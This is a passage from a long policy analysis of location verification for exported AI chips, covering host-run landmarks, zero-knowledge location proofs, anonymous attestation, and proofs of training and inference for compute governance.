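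Buyers should want the benefits of accepting verification guaranteed in writing. The June amendment only allows Commerce to propose looser rules for chips with the mechanisms, and Nvidia has not promised faster deliveries to neoclouds that install its software. If Washington collects the information and still refuses the licences, buyers will have given up some privacy for nothing and will be less willing to accept the next request for verification.

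### Are buyers turning to Chinese chips?

Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free", and that American allies would have to choose between better performance and what they see as more privacy. CSIS expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to benefit as well. It draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered, partly over American control of its embedded software but also, CSIS acknowledges, because of rising costs.

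Sales figures so far don't show the predicted shift. After state media called Nvidia's chips unsafe in the summer, Chinese companies ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, according to BGR. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports orders for more than 6 million of a weaker Nvidia card that is legal to export, at least twice as many as Nvidia could make in 2027. A rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales because the US and Chinese governments restricted them, not because customers feared backdoors.

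These figures show strong demand despite the allegations. They are weaker evidence of how tracking would affect demand, because nobody required location checks on those chips, and a buyer of smuggled B300s presumably plans to avoid such checks.

Chinese suppliers also have little to sell abroad at the moment. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at 1.6 million chips and China's total supply at up to 3.5 million, compared with domestic demand of well over 5 million. Beijing could still send some abroad for strategic reasons. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement within days. The announcement came less than a week after Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, too soon for tracking to have caused it.

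European and Israeli alternatives are even less developed, since no company in either place sells a comparable data-centre chip in large numbers. A buyer who chose Huawei to escape American oversight would have to trust firmware from a company subject to Chinese law.

The market-loss argument is more plausible over ten years than over one. When India was refused the Cray supercomputer it wanted, it responded by founding a state research centre to build its own, and had a working machine by 1991. Chinese investment in domestic chips has likewise followed American refusals. If the pattern holds, location checks might slow the search for alternatives if they lead to more export approvals, but would speed it up if the refusals continued unchanged. A tender in which a buyer chose a slower chip and gave tracking as the reason would be good evidence, but nobody seems to have produced one yet.

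### Four remedies

Host governments could run the landmark servers themselves. A Malaysian agency, for example, would ping the chips in Malaysia, keep the network addresses and timings, and send BIS only a pass or fail. Malaysia would get the chip records it has been asking for. At IAPS's prices, each server would cost a few thousand dollars a year. A host could report false passes, but BIS could reduce this risk by also timing the chips' replies to landmarks in neighbouring countries, or by giving the job to a verifier that both governments trust.

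Storing the data locally is simpler but achieves less. Nvidia would still control Fleet Intelligence's records if it kept them in Malaysia, and American authorities can often compel an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Local storage would offer real protection only if a local organisation held the records and the keys to them.

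Reciprocal access could mean that the host sees everything the United States sees about chips on its territory. This would pose little risk to BIS, except that a corrupt official might warn a smuggler. It could also mean that Malaysia can inspect chips in Texas, as the United States and Russia used to inspect each other's missile bases. Congress is very unlikely to agree to that, since the June amendment exempts chips inside the United States.

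Letting buyers inspect a chip's firmware addresses the fear of hidden functions. Governments do ask for this kind of access. Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware and source code to laboratories for testing. But inspection is difficult, as Britain found with Huawei. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in England where staff examined its code under British government oversight. In 2018 the oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

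A GPU buyer could compile the published code, hash it and compare the result with the measurement in the chip's attestation. The buyer would still have to trust the circuit that makes the measurement. Nvidia would probably resist publishing all its firmware, to protect its trade secrets, but it could publish the small part that answers location checks and show that this part is isolated from the rest.

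| Remedy | Complaint it answers best | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Host-run landmarks | A foreign state learns about national infrastructure | BIS still learns which chips passed; the host could cheat |
| Local data storage | The same, if a local organisation controls the records | American authorities may still reach data that Nvidia controls |
| Reciprocal access | The host knows less than Washington does | The United States still sees the data |
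| Buyer-inspectable firmware | Buyers can't check what the code does | Buyers must trust the hardware and check every update |

None of the four would stop Nvidia from being a gatekeeper, or stop American law from applying to the chip abroad. A buyer could reduce Nvidia's power through a contract that requires written rules, notice before any cut-off, and a right of appeal to someone outside the company. Only the two governments can settle how far American law should reach. Malaysia could, for example, make diversion a crime under its own law and use the results of the checks to enforce it. A Malaysian court would then decide the case of a company that moved its servers from Johor to Shenzhen.

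## Proving a chip's location without disclosing it

Even if a Malaysian agency ran the landmarks, BIS would learn which chips had passed, and the agency would hold their network addresses and timings. Such records can reveal more than legal compliance. IAPS suggested that regulators could use chip locations to find large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the models trained on them.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An operator might use such proofs to convince BIS that 9,970 of its 10,000 chips are in permitted places, without identifying those chips or giving their locations. Cryptographers have built most of the parts separately, but nobody seems to have combined them for AI chips.

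### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose Ana has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Ben is colour-blind and suspects they are the same colour. Ana wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. Ben takes one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He shows her the balls again, and Ana says whether he swapped. They do this 20 times.

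Ana is the prover and Ben the verifier. Their game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness.** An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. If the colours differ, Ana notices every swap and always answers correctly.
- **Soundness.** A cheating prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. If the balls are the same colour, Ana has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times is about one in a million.
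- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns only that the statement is true. Ben knows when he swapped, so he could have written out a full record of correct answers without Ana. A record that he could have produced alone can't teach him which ball is red.

The proof with the balls works for only one statement, but in the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a zero-knowledge proof exists for any statement that a computer could quickly check if it had the secret information. The prover and verifier agree on a program that does the checking. Both see its public inputs, but only the prover sees its private inputs. The proof shows that the prover knows private inputs that make the program output yes.

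Ana and Ben also had to exchange messages, which would be awkward to do for a million chips. A newer kind of proof, the zk-SNARK, is a single short message that anyone can check. According to *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024), zk-SNARKs were first widely used in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom.

### A location proof for AI chips

The design below is an illustration, and no published system matches it exactly. It starts with a chip registry, whose keeper reduces the list to one short value called the root hash. The keeper first hashes each entry, computing a short digest that changes if anything in the entry changes. It then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this with the results until only the root hash remains. If each entry includes a random number, the keeper can publish the root hash without revealing anything about the entries.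 In a registry of a million chips, an owner can prove that an entry is on the list by supplying the 20 digests that connect it to the root hash.

A landmark then times the chip's reply in the usual way, signs a statement listing the chip's key, the delay and the date, and gives it to the operator. An ordinary server at the data centre can build the proof hours later, so the slow cryptography doesn't affect the measured delay.

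The program would use these inputs:

| Public inputs, which BIS sees | Private inputs, which the operator keeps |
|---|---|
| The registry's root hash | The chip's certificate |
| The landmarks' public keys | The chip's registry entry and the digests connecting it to the root |
| The permitted area, as a cut-off delay for each landmark | The delays that the landmarks signed |
| The date | |

It would answer yes only if all of the following were true:

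1. The registry entry leads to the published root.
2. The certificate carries Nvidia's signature and belongs to the chip in that entry.
3. One of the listed landmarks signed a delay for this chip on this date.
4. The delay is below that landmark's cut-off.

If a chip in Singapore replied to a landmark in 2 milliseconds and the cut-off were 13, BIS would learn that the delay was under 13 milliseconds, but not that it was 2. If the public list contained landmarks in 40 countries, BIS wouldn't learn which of them had timed the chip, so as far as BIS could tell, the chip could be in Singapore, Norway or Brazil. If BIS knew which landmark the chip had passed, it would learn more about the chip's location.

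How much the proof hides depends on who keeps the registry. If BIS keeps it, as the June amendment would allow, BIS already has each chip's owner and declared location, and the proof hides little besides the measurements. The proof would hide much more if Nvidia or the host government kept the registry and gave BIS only the root. BIS would then need some assurance that the registry was complete, for example by comparing the number of entries with Nvidia's shipments.

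### Counting each chip once

If the proofs are anonymous, an operator with 31 chips could sell 30 to China and prove the location of the remaining one 31 times, and BIS would have no way to tell.

A one-time tag prevents this. When a chip joins the registry, its operator picks a secret random number for it, and the registry entry contains a commitment to that number. Each proof then includes a public tag:

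tag = hash(chip's secret number, date)

The program also checks that the operator calculated the tag correctly. Two proofs for the same chip on the same day have the same tag, so BIS can spot the repeat. The next day's tag looks unrelated, so BIS can't follow a chip from one day to the next. A serial number couldn't replace the secret number, because anyone with a list of serial numbers could calculate every chip's tag.

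Suppose an operator has a licence for 10,000 chips and submits 9,970 proofs on 5 December. BIS checks each proof, confirms that all the tags are different, and concludes that 30 chips are unaccounted for. If the operator submits 30 of the proofs twice to reach 10,000, BIS still counts only 9,970 different tags.

If tags change daily and 30 chips are missing on both Monday and Tuesday, BIS can't tell whether they are the same 30. Different chips missing each day would suggest routine maintenance, while the same 30 missing for a month would look more like smuggling. Tags that changed monthly would let BIS distinguish these cases, but would also let it follow each chip's daily passes for a month.

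An operator could reveal even less by combining the results into one proof that at least 9,950 different chips passed. The program could require the private list of registry entries to be in strictly ascending order, which rules out repeats without tags. BIS would then learn that the fleet met the threshold, but not exactly how many chips passed.

Connected cars raise a similar problem, since a car that changes its pseudonym for privacy could pass for several cars. *Zero-Knowledge Proof of Distinct Identity* (2024) proposes a zero-knowledge proof to prevent this.

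### Hiding the chip from the landmark

In this design BIS doesn't learn which chip replied, but the landmark can identify the chip because it checks the reply against the chip's key. Anonymous attestation could hide the chip's identity from the landmark too.

The simplest form uses a group signature. Every chip in a group has its own secret key, but one public key verifies all their signatures. A valid signature shows that some chip in the group signed, without showing which one. In most such schemes, a designated party can identify the signer.

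In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a version without that party. The manufacturer certifies a secret inside the device without seeing it, and the device later proves in zero knowledge that it has a certified secret. The device can also produce a different pseudonym for each purpose, which stays the same whenever that purpose is repeated. If the purpose is "location check, 5 December", the pseudonym works as a one-time tag. The landmark would sign the delay together with the pseudonym, and the operator's proof would privately link the pseudonym to a registry entry.

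This is the most mature of the techniques here. Standards for security chips in ordinary computers include it, and Intel built a related scheme into its processors, although in 2025 it retired the service that used the scheme to attest protected software. Nvidia's GPUs use individual certificates, so they would need at least new firmware and new credentials to support it. *Penrose* (2025), a GPU research paper on profiling GPUs in everyday use while preserving privacy, cites a 2016 version by Camenisch, Manu Drijvers and Anja Lehmann.

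Anonymity also makes it harder to deal with a stolen key. Nvidia can revoke an ordinary certificate if a thief copies its key, but with anonymous certificates it may not know which chip's key was copied. Daily pseudonyms help a little, because the real chip and the copy produce the same pseudonym if they both reply on the same day. They wouldn't help if the smuggler kept the real chip off the network and only the copy replied.

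### What researchers have built

*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the whole design. It defines zero-knowledge position verification, gives a protocol for it, and suggests using it to prove that a GPU is running in a US data centre. The protocol hides the delay even from the landmarks.

The protocol uses dummy replies to hide which permitted site the chip is at. Suppose there are two such sites, and replies from them reach the landmark 2 and 10 milliseconds after it sends a challenge. The landmark always receives two encrypted messages, one at each time, and can't distinguish the real reply from the dummy. If the chip is at the nearer site, the real reply arrives at 2 milliseconds and the dummy at 10. If the chip is at the farther site, the real reply can't arrive before 10 milliseconds, but the chip can send the dummy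 early enough to arrive at 2, even before the landmark issues the challenge, because the dummy doesn't depend on the challenge.

The prover then shows in zero knowledge that one of the messages is a correct reply and arrived at the right time for a permitted site. Before the timing starts, it commits to its encryption key, so it can't later invent a key that turns a dummy into a correct reply. An operator could also make an encrypted record every day, keep it sealed, and open a particular day's record only if an investigation required it.

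The protocol is still theoretical. Girish and colleagues assume perfectly synchronised clocks and instant computation, and report no implementation. The version that resists several cooperating cheaters uses quantum technology, while the classical version is secure only against a single cheater. The classical version might be enough for a chip whose key nobody can copy, because accomplices couldn't compute the chip's replies, but the paper does not prove this. The chance of successful cheating may also grow in proportion to the number of possible positions, so a map with 1,000 positions would need a much stronger underlying test than a single site.

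The proof also assumes that landmarks follow the rules. A dishonest landmark could send its challenge towards only one place and see whether the prover passes. Girish and colleagues think broadcasting every challenge might prevent this, but internet messages go to particular addresses, so the attack seems hard to prevent for AI chips.

Researchers have made more practical progress on the proof program. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (Jens Ernstberger and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) presents a method for proving that someone is in a region without giving their coordinates. Proof systems normally work with whole numbers, so the team built components that exactly reproduce floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for decimals. In a test where one person proved to another whether they were nearby, producing the proof took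 0.26 seconds, and the other person could check about 470 proofs a second. The Technical University of Munich (2025) says others could reuse the components to verify physical measurements, which would presumably include signal delays.

At those speeds, an operator would need 43 minutes to produce 9,970 proofs, and BIS would need 21 seconds to check them. A proof for a chip would take longer because the program would also have to check several signatures. Even if each proof took ten times as long, one server could produce the whole fleet's proofs in about seven hours, so computing time is unlikely to rule out a daily check.

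A proof of location may also be reusable for a purpose it wasn't made for. Ootani (2026), in *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*, studied apps that unlock digital content when the user is near a certain spot. If two items share a spot, a proof made for one can unlock the other. Ootani solved this by including the item's identity, the rules version, the time period and a fresh random number in the proof's public inputs, which added no measurable time. For chips, the public inputs should include the licence number and a random number from BIS, so that two operators can't use the same proof.

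Ootani's software runs and its code is public, but it relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. A cheat could then forge new proofs, but could not uncover the data hidden in old ones. *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (2025) instead uses STARKs to check whether a point is inside a zone. STARKs rely on hashes and should resist quantum computers.

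Most work on chip location still aims to make ordinary checks work. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list verifying chip location as an open problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but gives a timescale of two to four years. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a separate security chip that uses 5G signals to bound location and can act against a device that breaks the rules. It criticises landmark schemes and Nvidia's telemetry for only reporting whether a chip is in the permitted region. A report limited to that would be good for privacy, but Nvidia's software sends far more.

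### The landmark still gets an address

A zero-knowledge proof protects the data inside it, but landmarks time the chip's replies over the internet before the proof is made, and each reply comes from a network address. Even if the chip attested anonymously, whoever runs a landmark could look up that address and often learn the chip's operator and city.

The operator could hide the address by sending the messages through a relay, but the detour loosens the bound. Suppose the chip and the landmark are both in Singapore and the relay is in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km away. The challenge and the reply each travel 600 km, which adds at least 6 milliseconds in fibre. The measured delay rises from 2 milliseconds to 8, so the chip's maximum distance from the landmark at fibre speed rises from 200 km to 800 km, which still rules out Hainan.

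With a relay in Frankfurt, about 10,000 km away, the detour adds 200 milliseconds. This raises the maximum distance to more than 20,000 km, which is halfway round the world, so the measurement cannot rule out any location on Earth. Relays that wait for messages from several users and shuffle them give better anonymity, but each millisecond of waiting adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

BIS can't subtract the relay's delay, because a smuggler could exaggerate it. BIS would have to trust the relay to measure its own part of the journey. The relay would then be a landmark itself, and it would have the chip's address.

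*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes anonymous pings from the device to the landmark, but acknowledges that a landmark's owner could refuse to answer devices that don't identify themselves. An operator could partly solve this by sending all its replies through one gateway at the data centre. The landmark's owner would learn which site the replies came from, but with anonymous attestation couldn't tell which of the 10,000 chips had replied. The gateway adds very little delay, and the operator may not mind revealing the site if it is already public.

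### Which 30 chips failed?

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timing to detect anomalies first, then following up with video or on-site inspections. Anonymous proofs make the follow-up harder. BIS would know that 30 chips were missing but not which ones, so it couldn't ask to see them.

Thirty missing chips could have an innocent explanation. A fleet of this size normally replaces about 45 failed chips a year, so ordinary failures would take eight months to reach 30. Unplugged servers or a bad network switch might be more likely causes, and the operator could fix those within days.

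The system therefore needs a rule for when an operator must identify missing chips. For example, the operator could have 14 days to get them to pass, and then have to disclose the registry entries and secret numbers of any that still hadn't. BIS could use the secret numbers to calculate those chips' tags for 5 December and check that none was among the 9,970 it had received. If the operator tried to protect a smuggled chip by naming one that had passed, the named chip's tag would be on the list.

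If BIS had kept the old lists, it could also calculate the missing chips' earlier tags and find out when each chip had last passed. The other 9,970 chips would stay anonymous. This works only if the operator has a copy of each secret number. If the tag came from a secret locked inside the chip, as in direct anonymous attestation, the operator couldn't disclose that secret after the chip was gone.

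Opening group signatures doesn't solve this problem, because a chip that didn't reply left no signature to open. The opener could find the missing chips only by identifying all 9,970 that replied and crossing them off the registry, which would remove the anonymity of every compliant chip.

A rule could also ignore small shortfalls, but smugglers would then divert only as many chips as the rule allowed. If operators had to name missing chips only when more than 0.5% failed the location check, a company with 10,000 chips could divert 50, worth up to $1.7 million, without naming any.

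### A valid proof of a false location

A proof can show that a landmark signed a delay of 2 milliseconds, but not that the landmark measured the delay correctly. If someone bribes the landmark's operator, copies the chip's key or enters a false record in the registry, the program still outputs yes. Ootani describes the same limit for phones, where a user who feeds the software fake GPS coordinates gets a valid proof of a false location.

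Secrecy can also make such errors harder to notice. Someone with the raw records might see a chip's delay jump from 2 milliseconds to 11 and investigate whether the chip had moved. BIS would see a valid proof both times, because both delays are below the 13-millisecond cut-off.

Mistakes in the proof program are another danger. Many proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, as a clock does at 12. Suppose the program subtracts the squared distance from the squared radius and accepts any positive result. If the chip is outside the radius, the result should be negative, but it wraps around to a huge positive number and the program accepts it. Ootani describes this flaw and a related one in a prototype, where the prover could enter "in range" at any distance. Similar mistakes recur in deployed software. The solution is to make the program check the size of the number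 bit by bit, but nobody would notice from the proofs alone if that check were missing.

### Simpler ways to disclose less

The cheapest alternative is for a trusted third party to run the landmarks, keep the records and send BIS a signed statement that 9,970 of 10,000 chips passed. BIS would learn the same thing as it would from the proofs. The third party would hold the chips' identities, addresses and delays, but so would the landmarks in a zero-knowledge system without anonymous attestation. The main advantages of the proofs are that BIS wouldn't have to trust anyone to count honestly, and landmarks with different owners could contribute without pooling their records.

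Proving that a chip is in a coarse region takes even less technology, because the check only has to show that the chip is outside the forbidden countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that a chip can delay its replies until the measurement barely confirms that it is in the permitted region. The Singapore chip could wait 10 milliseconds, so that its reply took 12 milliseconds instead of 2, and still pass. The landmark's measurement would then show only that the chip was within 1,200 km at fibre speed, instead of 200 km. The delay uses up the same margin that a relay would need, and it hides little if the country has only one large data centre.

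Deleting each delay soon after recording a pass would also help, but the operator has to trust the landmark not to keep a copy.

| Method | What BIS receives | What the landmark could keep | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed count from a third party | Number of chips that passed | Identity, address and delay | Needs only ordinary landmarks and an accepted third party |
| Coarse region with added delay | Whether each chip passed | Identity, address and a vaguer delay | Probably needs a firmware update |
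| Short retention | Whether each chip passed | Nothing for long, if it follows the rule | Needs a rule and audits |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Number of chips that passed | Identity, address and delay | Researchers have tested similar proofs for phones and apps |
| Zero-knowledge proofs with anonymous attestation | Number of chips that passed | Address and delay | Nobody has shown it on AI chips |

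For American export controls, a signed count combined with coarse regions and short retention would provide most of the privacy of zero-knowledge proofs with a small fraction of the engineering effort. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful if governments could not agree on a third party to do the counting, as might happen under a treaty between the United States and China.

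## Proving how chips were used without disclosing the work

A company in Shenzhen can rent 5,000 GPUs in Johor, train a model on them and download the result while every GPU passes its location checks. BIS therefore needs evidence of who used the chips and for what purpose to enforce its remote-access rule.

### What a regulator might want proved

Three claims about use come up most often:

- **Total computing stayed below a limit.** O'Gara and colleagues give the example of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, under which developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later law or treaty could set a similar threshold.
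- **A training run happened as declared.** The developer states the data, the method and the amount of computing, and the regulator wants to know that the description is true.
- **The model in service is the declared one.** A provider might have promised to offer only a model that had passed certain safety tests.

None of these claims shows who the customer is, so an operator has to check identities to find out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes rules under which cloud companies would verify a large customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. It also notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and other commercial reasons. Proofs of use could still limit how many customers the operator has to name. If a rule applied only to training runs above a certain size, a customer that could prove it had stayed below that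 size might remain anonymous.

### Re-running parts of a training run

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat some of it. The idea comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which adapted "proof of learning", a 2021 method for settling who had trained a model. Shavit's scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses each chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator keeps the copy. The chip stores a hash of it.
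2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the stored hashes. For each one, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
4. The verifier picks random segments of the transcript. For each segment, a computer starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

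The chip snapshots have to come at random times, because otherwise an operator could load a harmless model just before each one.

Large training runs are much easier to catch than small ones because they leave traces on more chips. Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would need to examine for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days, if each chip saved a snapshot about every ten days. For an operator with 100,000 chips, the inspector would need to examine only 60 chips a year to catch a run of about 10^26 operations, but 24,300 a year to catch one the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations.

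### How many segments to check

The sampling formula for random return requests also applies here. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% of the segments false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have only a 26% chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

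The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, so checking can require little computing. If the transcript has 100,000 segments, re-running 300 takes 0.3% of the original computing. Storage is a bigger burden. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 1 TB, including the values needed to resume training, so 100,000 checkpoints would fill about 100 petabytes.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific models, reduces how much the developer must store. After each pass through the training data, the developer commits to all the checkpoints with one root hash, then keeps only the segments that the verifier selects. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only about once, so their developers would need to do this more often than once per pass, perhaps daily.

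By the same formula, a cheat that needs very few false segments is likely to escape the checks. For example, a developer could join two genuine training runs, presenting the end of one as the continuation of the other. Only the segment at the join would be false, and if there were 100,000 segments, 300 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends running tests that need little computation on every segment. A sudden jump in the weights between two checkpoints, for instance, would suggest a join.

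The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment exposes it, but researchers have published attacks that fool the original proof-of-learning method. A developer might also submit "training" code that copies the desired weights out of the data file, and re-running it would produce the same false result every time.

Shavit suggests that developers start from random weights generated by a known procedure, and commit to the data and its order before training begins. They then can't easily invent a false training history that would produce the finished model. This defence works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training and developers can't commit to that data in advance. The gap is serious because reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies train their best models.

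Even an honest re-run of training doesn't match the original exactly. GPUs may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow as training continues. The verifier therefore has to allow some error, which a cheat may be able to exploit. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments to the model calculated from the training data at a given step, and bases its tolerance on the variation among honest runs. Reuel and colleagues list proof of learning as an open problem. Six years of work on it have produced useful tests, but no general proof that a determined cheat will always fail.

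### What the re-running party sees

A computer that repeats a segment of training needs the weights from the start of that segment, the training code, the settings and the segment's data. Repeating the final segment produces the last checkpoint, which is the finished model, so anyone who does this on their own machines could keep a copy of a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

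Shavit proposes a small cluster of machines, cut off from the internet, that both sides trust. The developer would still have to load the secret files onto it, but the verifier would learn only whether the hashes matched, whether the segments reproduced and whether the model met the agreed rules.

### Turning a model into equations

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the computation itself, so no neutral machine has to see the model. The developer first commits to the weights, then proves that a particular result follows from them. To do this, the developer's software has to turn the model into equations:

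1. **Round the numbers.** Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the software multiplies each value by a fixed scale and rounds it. At a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.25 becomes 250 and an input of 1.5 becomes 1,500.
2. **Write an equation for each operation.** The product is 250 × 1,500 = 375,000. To return to the original scale, the software divides by 1,000 and gets 375, which stands for 0.375. The proof must show that 375,000 = 375 × 1,000 + remainder, and that the remainder is between 0 and 999.
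3. **Replace complicated functions with tables.** A model also uses exponentials and other functions that are awkward to write as simple equations. The software proves that each input and output appear together in a public table.
4. **Check the equations in bulk.** A large model needs trillions of equations, far too many to check one by one, so the verifier tests random combinations of them.

Random combinations let a verifier check a calculation with much less work than repeating it. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about a trillion multiplications. To check a claimed answer, a verifier can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list of 10,000 numbers, which takes about 300 million multiplications. A wrong answer almost never passes this check. Zero-knowledge proofs use a more elaborate method based on the same principle, and also hide the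 matrices.

GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, so a proof about a rounded copy of the computation doesn't directly establish what the GPU calculated. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for proving that an answer is close to the exact one even though both sides calculate approximately. The result is theoretical, but a regulator would face this problem in practice, because ordinary training runs are full of small rounding errors.

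### What the proofs cost

Proofs of inference, meaning the use of a finished model, have improved quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove a computation by GPT-2, a model with about 120 million parameters, six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024, took 388 seconds to do the same for Llama-2-7B, which is about 60 times larger, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

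*Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token (a token is a short piece of text). On a model with 32 billion parameters, *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes 15 to 24 seconds. Some of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, another system in the comparison, includes zero knowledge and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second on an H100, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token.

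Older estimates can overstate how long these proofs take. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate 803-second proof for every token. But *Sable*'s figure for the same system implies that those 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens. If so, proving the finished answer all at once would take about 13 minutes.

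Proofs of training are far behind. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is longer and often random, and that each step depends on the steps before it. The table gives typical results. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected or measured all the table's figures except those for zkLLM.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
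|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a language model | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step, image model | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | One training step, image model | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 18–21 MB | 0.4 s |

The time needed to prove a single training step varies a lot with the kind of network. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that a system called zkDL proves a step in under a second for a simple network with 10 million parameters. But language models are thousands of times larger and take many thousands of steps to train.

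zkLLMPoT looks much better than the other training systems because it avoids proving the training. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This could show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. It says nothing about how much computing went into the model or what data the developer used. Liang and colleagues also added up their times from tests of individual operations on made-up numbers, so a complete system may be slower.

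The verifier has to know which calculation a proof covers, so a proof of training normally still reveals the training method, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

### A frontier-scale run

A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. It would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

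Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, of which two run the model forwards and four work out how to change it. FlashProve's speed implies that proving the forward part takes about 112 times as long as computing it efficiently. If the other part has the same overhead, then:

- proving time ≈ 112 × 29 days, or about nine years on the same 100,000 GPUs
- cost ≈ 112 × $140 million, or about $16 billion

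The proof would take more than 400 years at the speed *Sable* gives for zkLLM on an older GPU. Even the nine-year estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody has proved training at close to this scale, and FlashProve's speed figure comes from short texts, which take relatively little computation to prove.

Proving every step is therefore not feasible for now, but a verifier could again rely on sampling. If the developer commits to 100,000 segments and proves 300 that the verifier picks at random, the proofs cost about a third as much as the training. That is expensive but conceivable, and nobody else has to see the weights. It would require a proof system that tolerates ordinary rounding errors in training, and the work of Das and colleagues could help with that. Another fifty-fold improvement, about as large as the one from zkLLM to its newest successors, would cut the cost of the proofs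 to less than 1% of the cost of training.

Sampling already looks affordable for a provider that wants to prove which model it serves. The provider could commit to all its answers, then prove that one in every thousand came from that model. If proving an answer costs about 112 times as much as producing it, this would add about 11% to the cost of serving the model. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

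*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples within the model instead, proving only some of its layers. The method has been tried on models up to Llama-2-70B, though the largest test was a single run. Sampling layers saves more, but a provider might change only one layer. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so proving eight at random would catch that change 10% of the time.

### Work that nobody declared

A correct proof shows that the declared work happened, but it doesn't rule out other work. An operator could prove every detail of a harmless training run while running a forbidden one on other chips. This is called the completeness problem, and neither re-running the declared work nor zero-knowledge proofs can solve it alone.

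The usual solution is to compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. An operator with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose it proves work that accounts for 5.4 million of those hours. The chips may have been idle for the other 1.8 million, but at 40% of peak speed they could have performed about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, enough to train GPT-3 eight times.

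For small operators, the number of chips may be enough to show that they stayed under the limit. Reaching 10^26 operations in a year takes at least 3,200 H100s running constantly at their half-precision peak, or about 1,600 if they use faster 8-bit arithmetic. An operator with 500 H100s can't break the limit alone, whatever it runs, but it could contribute to a larger run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may increasingly be able to spread training across many sites.

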